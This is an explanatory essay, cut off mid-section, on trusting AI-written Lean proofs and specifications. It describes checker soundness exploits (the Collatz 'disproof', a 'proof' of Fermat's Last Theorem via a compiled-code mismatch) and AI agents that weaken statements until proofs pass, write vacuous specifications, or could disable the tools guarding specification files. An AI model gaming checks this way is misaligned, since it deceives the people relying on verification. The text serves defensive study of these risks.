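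### The July "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

A Lean file can contain programs, called metaprograms, that run while Lean processes the file. Tactics are one kind. Most of what a user writes goes through a front end, which translates it for the checker and catches many errors. A metaprogram can bypass the front end and send a definition straight to the checker.

On 22 July Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to get a proof of False accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the checker. A metaprogram in that position could already pass off a bad proof in more direct ways.

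The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even and otherwise multiplied by three and increased by one. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

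*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to how Lean's checker handled nested types. A Lean user defines a new type by listing the ways to build its values. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because it mentions trees inside another type, the list. To handle it, the checker generates an auxiliary type, in effect a list that holds only trees. Some types have parameters that their contents never use. The checker dropped these parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, and it never examined the expressions the user had supplied for them. A user could put a meaningless expression there and use it to prove False.

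nanoda did examine those expressions, but it had an unrelated bug in how it checked expressions that extract one part of a larger value. Kumar's proof placed an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the one spot that the official checker skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and Kumar's proof passed only a version of nanoda that was a week old. The current version would have rejected it.

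On 28 July Gopinathan, who had organized the fuzzing of lean-zip in April, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

A second checker offers less protection against an author who knows of one bug in each program and can write one proof that exploits both. Kumar believes the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that models had become strong enough to find the bug in Lean's checker.

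A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official program, and reports that it ran 20 to 50 percent slower. The official program is written in C++ and lean4lean in Lean, but Carneiro had copied the official program's treatment of these type definitions, so the change of language did not prevent the bug. Carneiro is also proving lean4lean correct, and de Moura says that completing the proof for this part of the checker would have exposed the bug.

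### The August bug hunt

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers examine the official checker with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The AI found further programming mistakes, which the developers fixed with six changes. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), say that three of these changes fixed soundness problems and a fourth fixed a possible one. One problem arose because an author could give a definition a name that clashed with those the checker generates for its auxiliary types. In another, the checker failed to recognize some types that might belong to the part of Lean's logic reserved for statements.

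nanoda caught all the mistakes. This is better evidence for independent checkers than the Collatz case is against them, although it covers only mistakes that the AI found.

According to the notes, most of the bugs depended on a malicious metaprogram sharing a process with the checker, so they did not affect users of comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors. The Collatz bug and the one about types reserved for statements did affect comparator users, unless they also ran an independent checker such as nanoda.

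### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

In the Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

The marks that the editor shows beside an accepted theorem are usually enough to confirm an honest proof. A user can also print the theorem's axioms to see whether it relies on an earlier result with an unfinished proof. Another tool reruns the checker on the stored proofs and catches theorems that a metaprogram added unchecked. But this tool assumes that the stored files are correctly formatted, and an attacker could corrupt them. The author's metaprograms may also have taken over the computer while Lean was compiling the project, which would make any later check on that computer unreliable.

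Comparator deals with both problems. Lean's developers built it for a series of mathematics competitions between AI systems. Lean's *Comparator* and the manual describe the procedure:

1. The user writes a challenge file that states the theorem and has a placeholder instead of a proof. The author sends a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
2. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, which restricts what the author's metaprograms can change.
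3. A separate program exports the definitions and proofs as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on are the same in both files, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. One or more proof checkers check the exported proof from the beginning.

The author's metaprograms cannot interfere with the last two steps, because the exported file contains no code to run. Hulin's bug was therefore harmless to comparator users. The Collatz bug survived the export because the faulty definition was part of the exported data. Only a second checker could have stopped it, and at the time comparator ran nanoda only if the user asked. Lean's developers have since made nanoda the default in the online version.

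The order of the steps also matters. If a user compiles the solution outside the sandbox before running comparator, the solution may rewrite the challenge file, and comparator will then check a proof of a different theorem.

Comparator can't fully check an answer when the challenge requires a definition as well as a proof. For example, a challenge may be to settle whether a conjecture is true by defining the answer as "true" or "false" and proving that it is equivalent to the conjecture. The author could instead define the answer as the conjecture itself, and comparator would accept the trivial proof that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. According to the documentation, every such definition therefore needs a further check, possibly by a person.

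Since October, Lean has also included a command, "lake check", which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes the command's "paranoid" mode, which runs four more checkers and a version of the official checker that stops if it detects memory corruption. The manual recommends the same mode for comparator. Users still have to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox and comparator itself, and assume that no error affects all the checkers. They also have to make sure the challenge states what they meant.

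### Paulson and de Moura on the design of proof checkers

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson (2026), a developer of Isabelle, drew a different lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* He argued that Milner's LCF had made it unnecessary to store whole proofs for rechecking. He knew of no case where an independent checker had found a soundness error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed. He compared independent checking to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't work either.

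He also criticized checkers like Lean's for doing too much. Systems such as Isabelle start from a few basic principles and construct recursive types and functions from them. This is tedious, but a mistake in the construction cannot introduce a contradiction, because the small checker has to accept every step. In Lean and Rocq, the checker itself handles much of this work. The Collatz bug was in Lean's handling of nested types, and several of Rocq's soundness bugs involved recursive functions. Paulson acknowledged soundness bugs in Isabelle too. He recommended HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to users whose main concern is soundness.

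De Moura defends stored proofs in his postmortem, which appeared two days later and does not mention Paulson. Some people had suggested restricting metaprograms so that nobody could send a faulty definition to the checker. He called this misguided because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The checker has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process, and he considers this separation one of the main advantages of stored proofs.

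De Moura's argument is stronger when authors are untrusted. The protection in an LCF-style system depends on its programming language, and a hostile author can look for bugs in that too. With a stored proof, a different checker on another computer can check it without running any of the author's code. The August results also weaken Paulson's objection that independent checkers had never caught anything, although nobody had used those bugs to pass off a false theorem.

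Paulson has the stronger argument about size. The Collatz bug and the clash of names both arose in machinery that Isabelle keeps outside its checker. Lean's developers have begun to simplify Lean's logic, partly to make checkers easier to write.

### How Breitner and Claude built con-leche

Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people worried that summer about AI models finding bugs in proof checkers, and some wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. He considered the second worry theoretical. He had not seen any agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked, only publicity stunts that made it look as if one had. Some exploits may have gone unnoticed, but his experience suggests that the known bugs were found by people looking for them.

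He thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false statement. Carneiro's proof about lean4lean was unfinished, so on 30 July Breitner asked Claude to help him modify nanoda instead, so that it would use set theory, a simpler and better understood system, to justify each of its steps.

The idea is to interpret every Lean expression e as a set, written [e]. When the checker concludes that e has type t, it must also prove [e] ∈ [t]. When it replaces e with e′, it must prove [e] = [e′]. As in Automath, the type of a proof is the statement it proves. False has no proofs, so its set is empty. If the checker accepted an expression p as a proof of False, it would have shown that

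*[p] ∈ ∅,*

which is impossible, because the empty set has no members. A checker that justifies every step in this way can't accept a proof of False as long as set theory is consistent.

After a few weeks this checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but it was too slow to be practical. It had to build and keep a large number of statements about sets, and it had to repeat checks that an ordinary checker can skip. For example, it could replace "the function that adds one, applied to 3" with "3 + 1" only after confirming that 3 belongs to the set on which the function is defined. Knowing that the result belongs to some set does not establish this, so the checker had to work it out again.

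con-leche avoids the extra work because, like CompCert, it has one proof about the program itself. The theorem concerns environments. An environment is a collection of definitions, axioms and theorems that the checker has accepted. Every environment that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation like the one above in which everything in the environment holds. No such model can contain a proof of False.

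Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, and de Moura says Breitner supervised it heavily. The proof does not slow the checker down. When checking all of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31 percent fewer instructions than the official checker, and it finishes in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

Breitner also extracted from the abandoned design a tool that can construct any of Lean's inductive types, including nested ones, from five basic types. Paulson had wondered why systems like Lean could not do this. The tool shows that they can, but Lean's checker applies the rules for computing with a nested type automatically, whereas some of these rules are only proved equations in the constructed version. A checker based on the construction would have to use those equations to justify steps that the official checker carries out directly.

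### What con-leche's proof assumes

The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that set theory and a logic like Lean's can each be translated into the other. Translating Lean's kind of logic into set theory requires adding to the usual axioms the assumption that certain very large sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist.

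Mamino and Lorenzo Bresolin made the connection more exact (Mamino 2026, *Reflections on Trusting Lean*). They proved that Lean's logic and set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Statements about what a program computes can be written in second-order arithmetic. So anyone who accepts this set theory has no reason to distrust what Lean's logic proves about programs, though a particular checker may still implement the logic incorrectly.

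Lean's official checker verified con-leche's proof, so an unknown bug in that checker could in principle have let a faulty proof through. This could only have happened if Claude's proof exploited the bug, by accident or otherwise. Rechecking the proof with other checkers reduces the risk.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. Rejecting a valid proof is safe, but it can be inconvenient.

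Con-leche's theorem, like lean-zip's, does not cover Lean's compiler or its runtime, which contained the overflow found in April. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes another mismatch, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6. When a program asked for one byte at an enormous position in a text, Lean's logic gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean optionally lets proofs rely on the results of compiled code, so Trail of Bits could combine the two answers into a contradiction and use it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The official checker was not at fault, and the proof's list of axioms showed that it relied on compiled code. But con-leche is compiled Lean code, so a similar mismatch could make it behave differently from the program in its theorem.

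Breitner responded with a second version, con-ron. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the Rust version refines con-leche's checking algorithm. Rust has its own compiler and runtime, so the same compiler or runtime bug is very unlikely to affect both versions. However, con-ron's guarantee depends on con-leche's consistency proof. An error in that proof would affect both, which is a good reason to keep running nanoda as well.

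### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read that day, so trust in it depended on the proof checkers.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran them with the help of Claude Code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results by that evening:

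| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche, latest version | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| nanoda | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| lean4lean, one file at a time | Accepted | Not given |
| Official checker, one file at a time | Accepted | Not given |
| Official checker, on the exported proof | Still running | Uses a single thread |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions included with Lean | Declined | Not given |

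The versions of con-leche and con-ron included with Lean did not support one type definition in the proof, so they stopped without accepting or rejecting it. lean4lean reached its computation limit in five of the 175,187 files, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. By then the official checker, con-leche, con-ron and several independent programs had all accepted the exported proof. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines and obtained the same export file. Two tools had confirmed that the theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined long before Alpöge's proof.

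This is the strongest demonstration so far that people can accept an enormous proof without trusting its author. A false proof would have had to get past several checkers, including two with proofs of consistency, and the proof's own code could not interfere with any of them. Speed also mattered, because the official checker alone would not have produced a verdict on the exported proof that evening.

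### Proofs that outgrow the checkers

Formal proofs are quickly getting longer. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, reports that it took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days.

Anthropic asked an outside mathematician to look at that proof, but his computer quickly ran out of memory trying to compile it, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. But whoever controls a machine can control what it reports, so a user who distrusted the author would need a different machine. The Riemann proof was easier to check independently, because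 anyone with a large enough computer could download the exported file. con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it.

De Moura reports that one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. The exported Riemann proof filled 61.6 gigabytes, or about 3.6 kilobytes for each line of the original. At that rate, a billion lines would produce 3.6 terabytes. Even a small change currently requires exporting and checking everything again. De Moura says the current method will not work at this size. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and on independent checkers that can recheck only the changed parts.

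## AI-built projects that leave people only the specification to read

A reliable proof checker is of little use without the right statement to prove, and new programs rarely come with a statement that experts have already examined. Somebody has to write the statement, and somebody has to check that it means what the user wants. In three projects from 2026, AI agents wrote nearly all the code and proofs, and people were supposed to read only the statements.

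### What the projects proved and what they still trust

3D design programs store a solid shape as a mesh, a surface made of triangles. A basic operation is computing the intersection of two shapes, the part they share. This is hard to get right when corners, edges or faces of the two shapes coincide exactly. In *Show HN*, a post on Hacker News, the programmer permute presented a Lean library that computes intersections, with a proof that the resulting surface is exactly right. permute guided an AI agent through a series of milestones, and the agent wrote more than 1,000 lines of code and 60,000 lines of proof. schildep's GitHub repository for the library, *verified-3d-mesh-intersection*, has the slogan "trust 93 lines of spec". permute points out that random testing would be unlikely to find the difficult cases because they are very rare, but the proof covers every input.

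According to permute, a reviewer has to trust only the 93 lines and Lean's proof checker. Users also have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, as lean-zip's users do, and whatever code connects the library to the rest of a program. In permute's demonstration, a shape once appeared to have holes because of an overflow in unproven code that converted the library's exact fractions to the less precise numbers that graphics cards use.

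Solvers are programs that look for values satisfying a list of conditions. Security analysts use them to find out, for example, whether an attacker has any way into a system. If a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it, but if it answers that there is none, there is nothing to look at. Some solvers therefore also produce a certificate, a proof that no solution exists. Suppose x and y can each be true or false, and must meet four conditions:

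1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

The certificate needs two steps. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would fail, so x must be true. Condition 3 then makes y true, and condition 4 fails. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so a checker doesn't have to search for them.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents built checkers for certificates like this and proved that whenever a checker accepts, the conditions have no solution. For most kinds of certificate, the agents produced one checker from Isabelle and a faster one in Rust, which they verified with the tool Verus. Verus relies on the solver z3, so the agents used their checkers on all 3,726 z3 answers that Verus needed for 20 programs, including the checkers themselves. The project also uncovered errors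 in three existing proof checkers and five solvers.

The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. People review 2,546 lines of Isabelle definitions and another 2,538 lines that restate them for Verus. Philipp says people must still trust, among other things, Isabelle's proof checker, several compilers and the part of Verus that translates Rust into logic. He knows of three bugs in that translator that each let Verus accept a false statement. These bugs do no harm as long as a checker that doesn't depend on Verus accepts the same certificate.

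The list also includes nearly 10,000 lines of parsers, output routines and tools that enforce the project's rules. An untrusted AI wrote this code, no proof covers it, and no person has reviewed it. Philipp relied on second implementations and systematic testing instead. These are sensible precautions, but users of the checkers still have to trust the code.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, extended the approach to hardware. In five weeks Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed AI agents that produced a compiler, a small multitasking system and a processor design, with Lean proofs at each level. Using what he calls the Salt method, he set out the requirements in ordinary language, decided major design questions about once a day, and read none of the proofs. The method leaves a person to read simplified statements of what the agents proved, which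 total 1,884 lines for the compiler, system and processor.

Lean's proof checker checks the step from the specification to the hardware descriptions that the agents generated from Lean. After that, Hickey relies on solvers and other tools that compare successive versions of the circuit. Most of the processor did not come from Lean. In the design he first submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which store one bit each, came from checked Lean output, and the agents wrote the hardware code for the other 614 directly. Hickey reports these limits himself and notes that no physical chip exists yet.

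### The definitions behind a short statement

The length of a theorem says little about how much a person has to read, because every term in it has a definition. permute's specification defines the solid inside a mesh as the points that the surface encloses, without the surface itself. This suits intersections. If two boxes merely touch along a face, they have no inner points in common, so their intersection is empty. For a library that merged shapes, the natural formula would be:

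*solid(union(A, B)) = solid(A) ∪ solid(B)*

The symbol ∪ collects all the points in either solid, but with the same definition of "solid", this formula would be wrong. When two boxes touch along a face, the points on that face belong to neither solid, so the merged box would need an infinitely thin gap through the middle. permute explains that the specification for merging would have to count the surface as part of the solid. A reader who checked only the formula would not see this difference in the definition.

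The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, gives much longer examples. Mathlib lacks some of the concepts in the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, so a Lean version of the conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement takes five lines, but the file imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, including about 5,600 lines of definitions that matter. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

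| Statement | Lines a reader has to check |
|---|---|
| Intersection of two meshes | 93 |
| Philipp's simplest certificate checker | 26 in Isabelle and 276 for Verus |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 |
| Console output of xv6 | About 26,000 |

Buzzard considers the proof the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct. If the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof would not rule out a definition so broad that every group satisfied it, because the theorem would then be true and very easy to prove.

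Line counts also don't measure how hard the lines are to understand. One commenter on permute's post expected to understand thousands of lines of bad code more easily than the 93 lines of mathematics. permute, who had found such notation hard before taking a university course, recommended an introduction to set theory. So even if a specification is short, far fewer people may be able to check it than can read ordinary code.

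### Proved statements that miss the claim

Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about Lean code before accepting that it confirms a result, especially if AI wrote it. The first two are whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, so readers cannot assume from "checked in Lean" that the result in a paper's title was checked.

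Trying to prove a statement exposes some mistakes in it. Buzzard shows a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 gives a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it.

A similar slip in an assumption makes the proof easier. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a test of AI translators. One translator received a deliberately wrong piece of algebra, in which 3ˣ = 5 leads to 3ˣ⁺² = 51 instead of 45, and wrote it in Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion has a valid proof. All the specially trained translators in the test silently made changes of this kind, and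 those that translated correct statements best made the most. An agent that keeps changing a statement until a proof succeeds will therefore tend to keep the errors that weaken the statement.

A valid proof can also be about the wrong input. Philipp's project found that a solver called Sundance ignored instructions to discard earlier conditions. For example, if a file required x to be 1, withdrew that condition, and then required x to be 2, Sundance reported a contradiction and supplied a proof. The agents' verified checker accepted the proof because it read only the combined list of conditions that Sundance had written out. The project's checkers for z3 avoid this by reading the original file, much as the host in proof-carrying code derives its own formula from the program it received.

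### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Published error rates range from a few percent to nearly 100 percent, mostly because researchers have counted different things. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny. The model attempted each of 164 simple programming tasks ten times, and Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the clause that specifies what a program's result must satisfy. For those programs, Dafny had confirmed properties such as termination, but not that the answer was right. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that used a definition from the separate specification.

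That last figure exaggerates the problem, since a postcondition can be meaningful without using such a definition. The original method's prompt also included an example with no postcondition. The result is mainly a warning against reporting only the share of programs a verifier accepted. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every program to have a postcondition tied to the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, between 11 and 15 percent of its proven programs still failed hidden tests. A likely cause is a specification that leaves out part of the task, though a test can also fail for other reasons, such as a bug in the conversion to Rust.

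*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the source of the success rates that Tegmark reported for Dafny, Rust and Lean, gives a similar figure. The researchers inspected a random sample of the successful programs by hand and judged roughly 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent poor translations of the original. In about a quarter of the successes, then, the AI had solved a different task from the intended one. Some of the weak specifications came from the original sources, so AI translation did not cause all of the weaknesses.

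Most of these errors look like omissions rather than cheating. *Re:Form* (2025) reports on a model trained to write Dafny specifications. Of 115 failures the researchers analysed, 60 were specifications weaker than the correct one, 51 could not be verified, and only 4 were trivial. The weak ones are the most dangerous because the program often passed verification on its own and failed only when the researchers compared its specification with the correct one. For C programs, *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that models rarely wrote contradictory specifications. More often, the specifications did not compile or lacked enough detail for a proof, and users notice both problems immediately.

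Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes answering two questions that proof checking can't resolve. One is whether the specification describes what people want. For a queue that several threads share, somebody has to decide whether the important property is the order of items, memory safety or freedom from deadlock, and whether memory allocation can fail. The other is whether the formal model matches the code. If an AI reads a program and writes a description of it in Lean, a proof about the description may not apply to the program.

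Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which Claude was asked to describe etcd, a widely used database, in a formal language, and returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm that etcd implements. The description passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the real system. They recommend using a translator with fixed, verified rules instead of a language model, or at least running the description and the program on the same random inputs. The three AI-built projects mostly avoid this problem because permute's library is written in Lean, the language of its proof, and Verus works on the Rust code itself.

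Asking another AI to judge the specification helps, but not enough. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a larger failure. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. It reported that 56 percent of the target statements in one of the books had been formalized, but a Lean user who examined that book could not find a formalized target statement without a fatal error.

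### Making a specification hard to get wrong

Hickey fixes the requirements before any code exists. He says a specification written after the code "is a description". He writes down the objective in ordinary language, and agents look for contradictions, gaps and cases it should exclude. They then interview him to settle what he wants. They produce a full set of requirements, with success criteria, which the agents may not redefine later. This process partly meets De Millo and colleagues' demand for independent origins, although the same agents later turn the requirements into formulas.

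Philipp's system enforces the rule with software. After a review, a tool refuses attempts by the programming agents to edit the specification. An agent that considers a specification unworkable can only report this, with evidence. When Philipp tested the system with deliberate attacks, the verified checkers held, but some attacks got past the tools that protect the files. These tools run under the same user account as the agents, so a determined agent could disable them. It is safer to keep the specification where the code's author cannot reach it. *SafeVerify*, a script for Lean, and comparator both compare submitted code with a specification that the user holds. These protections do not help if the specification was wrong from the start.

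Both projects also require agents to declare what they have not proved. Philipp's agents attach a list to each program that names and justifies every trusted parser, output routine and unproven assumption. A separate tool searches the code for shortcuts that are not on the list. Under Hickey's rules, an unproven assumption must appear in the theorem itself, so a reader can see it without searching the rest of the project. A label says whether the agents still have to prove it or it belongs to another field, such as semiconductor physics.

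The most direct test of a specification is to give it wrong answers. Vempaty and colleagues use the example of a program that returns the largest number in a list. Suppose the specification has a definition called MaxCorrect that requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 can then be proved to meet the specification, even though it returns the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7. A tool can turn the specification into a small program and check whether it accepts 7 and rejects 0 for that list. If it accepts both, it is too weak. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that tests with known answers consistently exposed weak postconditions, including some on programs that had already passed verification. With such tests and up to eight attempts, a combination of two models succeeded on 98.2 percent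 of 110 Dafny programs.

Reviewers can also look for a specific false result that the system accepts. In Philipp's project, separate AI agents carried out six reviews of the definitions of a language that Verus uses internally. Four of the reviews found faults, though the tool built on those definitions had reported complete success each time. One reviewer constructed an input that two parts of the system read differently, which led the system to certify a false proof. Philipp kept the input as a permanent test. But nearly all his agents ran on the same model, so a reviewer could easily share the author's misunderstanding.

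Another method is to damage the program and see whether the proof still succeeds, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. Philipp's project tried 492 altered versions of working code, and verification rejected 396. Many of the others were harmless. For example, some checkers now rejected valid certificates, which the specification allows. But others passed because the theorem did not cover the final output. One such checker printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. After the agents extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict, verification rejected all 23 alterations of this kind.

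Isabelle could also run some of the definitions directly, and on 958 small logic programs it gave the same answers as an established solver. Such tests are useful because a faithful copy of a published standard repeats any errors in it. In the standard language for solvers, the reviewers found one definition with a misplaced parenthesis and another that, read literally, gave different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs.

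Wrong answers test a specification only where somebody thought to look, so a person still has to understand it. Hickey's agents make this easier by restating each specification in simpler terms. If S is the full specification and S′ the simpler version, Lean checks two proofs:

*The program satisfies S.*
*Anything that satisfies S also satisfies S′.*

The program therefore satisfies S′, and a person who wants only S′ doesn't need to read S. For a sorting routine, S might consist of the two clauses about order and repeated values, written with several auxiliary definitions. S′ might require that sort([3, 1, 3]) = [1, 3, 3] and that the output always be as long as the input. A routine that always returns the empty list fails both requirements.

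A restatement can leave things out, but it can't guarantee more than the agents proved. This is valuable because the AI can write the restatement too. If it wrote a meaningless S′, a reader could recognize that. The protection ends if the reader approves S′ and assumes that S covers everything else. A routine that satisfied only this S′ could return [0, 0, 0] for most lists of three numbers.

### Whether a machine could do the translation

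If AI could be relied on to turn ordinary language into formulas, people would not have to read formulas at all. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI can do this faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook with an endless list of equations, which a computer program can print one by one. For an equation p, the textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which

*p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0*

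has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is elementary, but r exists only if there is such an n. A faithful translator would have to find out whether there is, and refuse to translate the remark if not. With nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can decide this for every equation on the list. It would remain impossible even with a device that could tell whether any given program eventually stops, a problem that Turing proved no algorithm can solve. Bastounis and colleagues show that other cases are harder still, without limit.

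An AI might instead keep trying translations until Lean accepts one. That does not work either, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 for every n, so the n in the textbook does not exist. Lean still sets n to 0 and r to 1, and accepts the proof.

Software specifications can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a user asks for a program that gives each new job to the free machine with the lowest number, and an AI translates the request into a specification using Lean's function. When every machine is busy, the set of free machines is empty, so the specification requires the program to give the job to machine 0. A program that overloads machine 0 can then be proved to meet the specification. A test with no free machines would catch the error, and so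 would a reader who knew that the function returns 0 for an empty set.

The impossibility result matters much less for software. It rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is always right, but a useful translator can refuse to answer. It could require a proof that each thing a specification mentions exists, and return the text to the user if it can't find one. Such a translator would reject some meaningful specifications, just as the eBPF verifier rejects some safe programs, but it would never use 0 in place of a missing value. In the example of the machines, a computer can easily decide whether a free machine exists by looking for one.

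Bastounis and colleagues also object that a Lean proof may not follow the written proof it accompanies. One estimate in OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, uses four extra derivatives, but the Lean version needs five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but say it doesn't show that the written argument is right. This matters to mathematicians, who want to learn from the argument. People who use software rely only on the theorem, so they lose nothing if the AI finds a different proof.

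Their simplest example applies fully to software. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many prime numbers" are both true, and Lean would accept a proof of either. If an AI changes one into the other, only somebody who knows which was intended can tell that it is wrong. Using fixed rules to translate English into formal statements can reduce this risk. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) shows that existing proof assistants can interpret some English sentences using a defined grammar and dictionary. The English sentence is then the specification itself, although its reader still has to trust the dictionary.

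Fixed rules cannot supply a decision that the user never made. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that one sentence can have several faithful translations. For example, a user might ask the AI to remove duplicate entries from a customer list without specifying whether to keep the oldest entry or the newest. Both versions are easy to specify and prove, but a customer who has moved house will get their post under only one of them. Either the AI has to ask, as Hickey's agents do in their interviews, or somebody has to notice the choice when reading the specification.

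## Dual_EC and digital signatures, or what a specification permits

A program can meet a specification that the user understands perfectly and still serve the author's interests against the user's. This can happen if the specification requires something harmful, as with the standardized random-number generator Dual_EC, or if it leaves the author a choice, as with digital signatures.

### Dual_EC's constants

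Cryptographic programs need numbers that nobody else can predict, for example to use as keys. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long stream of such numbers. It keeps an internal state, and anyone who learns the state can calculate the later output.

Dual_EC works with an elliptic curve, which here means a very large but finite set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point P by a whole number s means adding s copies of P together. Computers do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, and the internal state is a number s. Writing x(…) for the first coordinate of a point, the generator calculates:

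*output = x(sQ), without its top 16 bits*

*next state = x(sP)*

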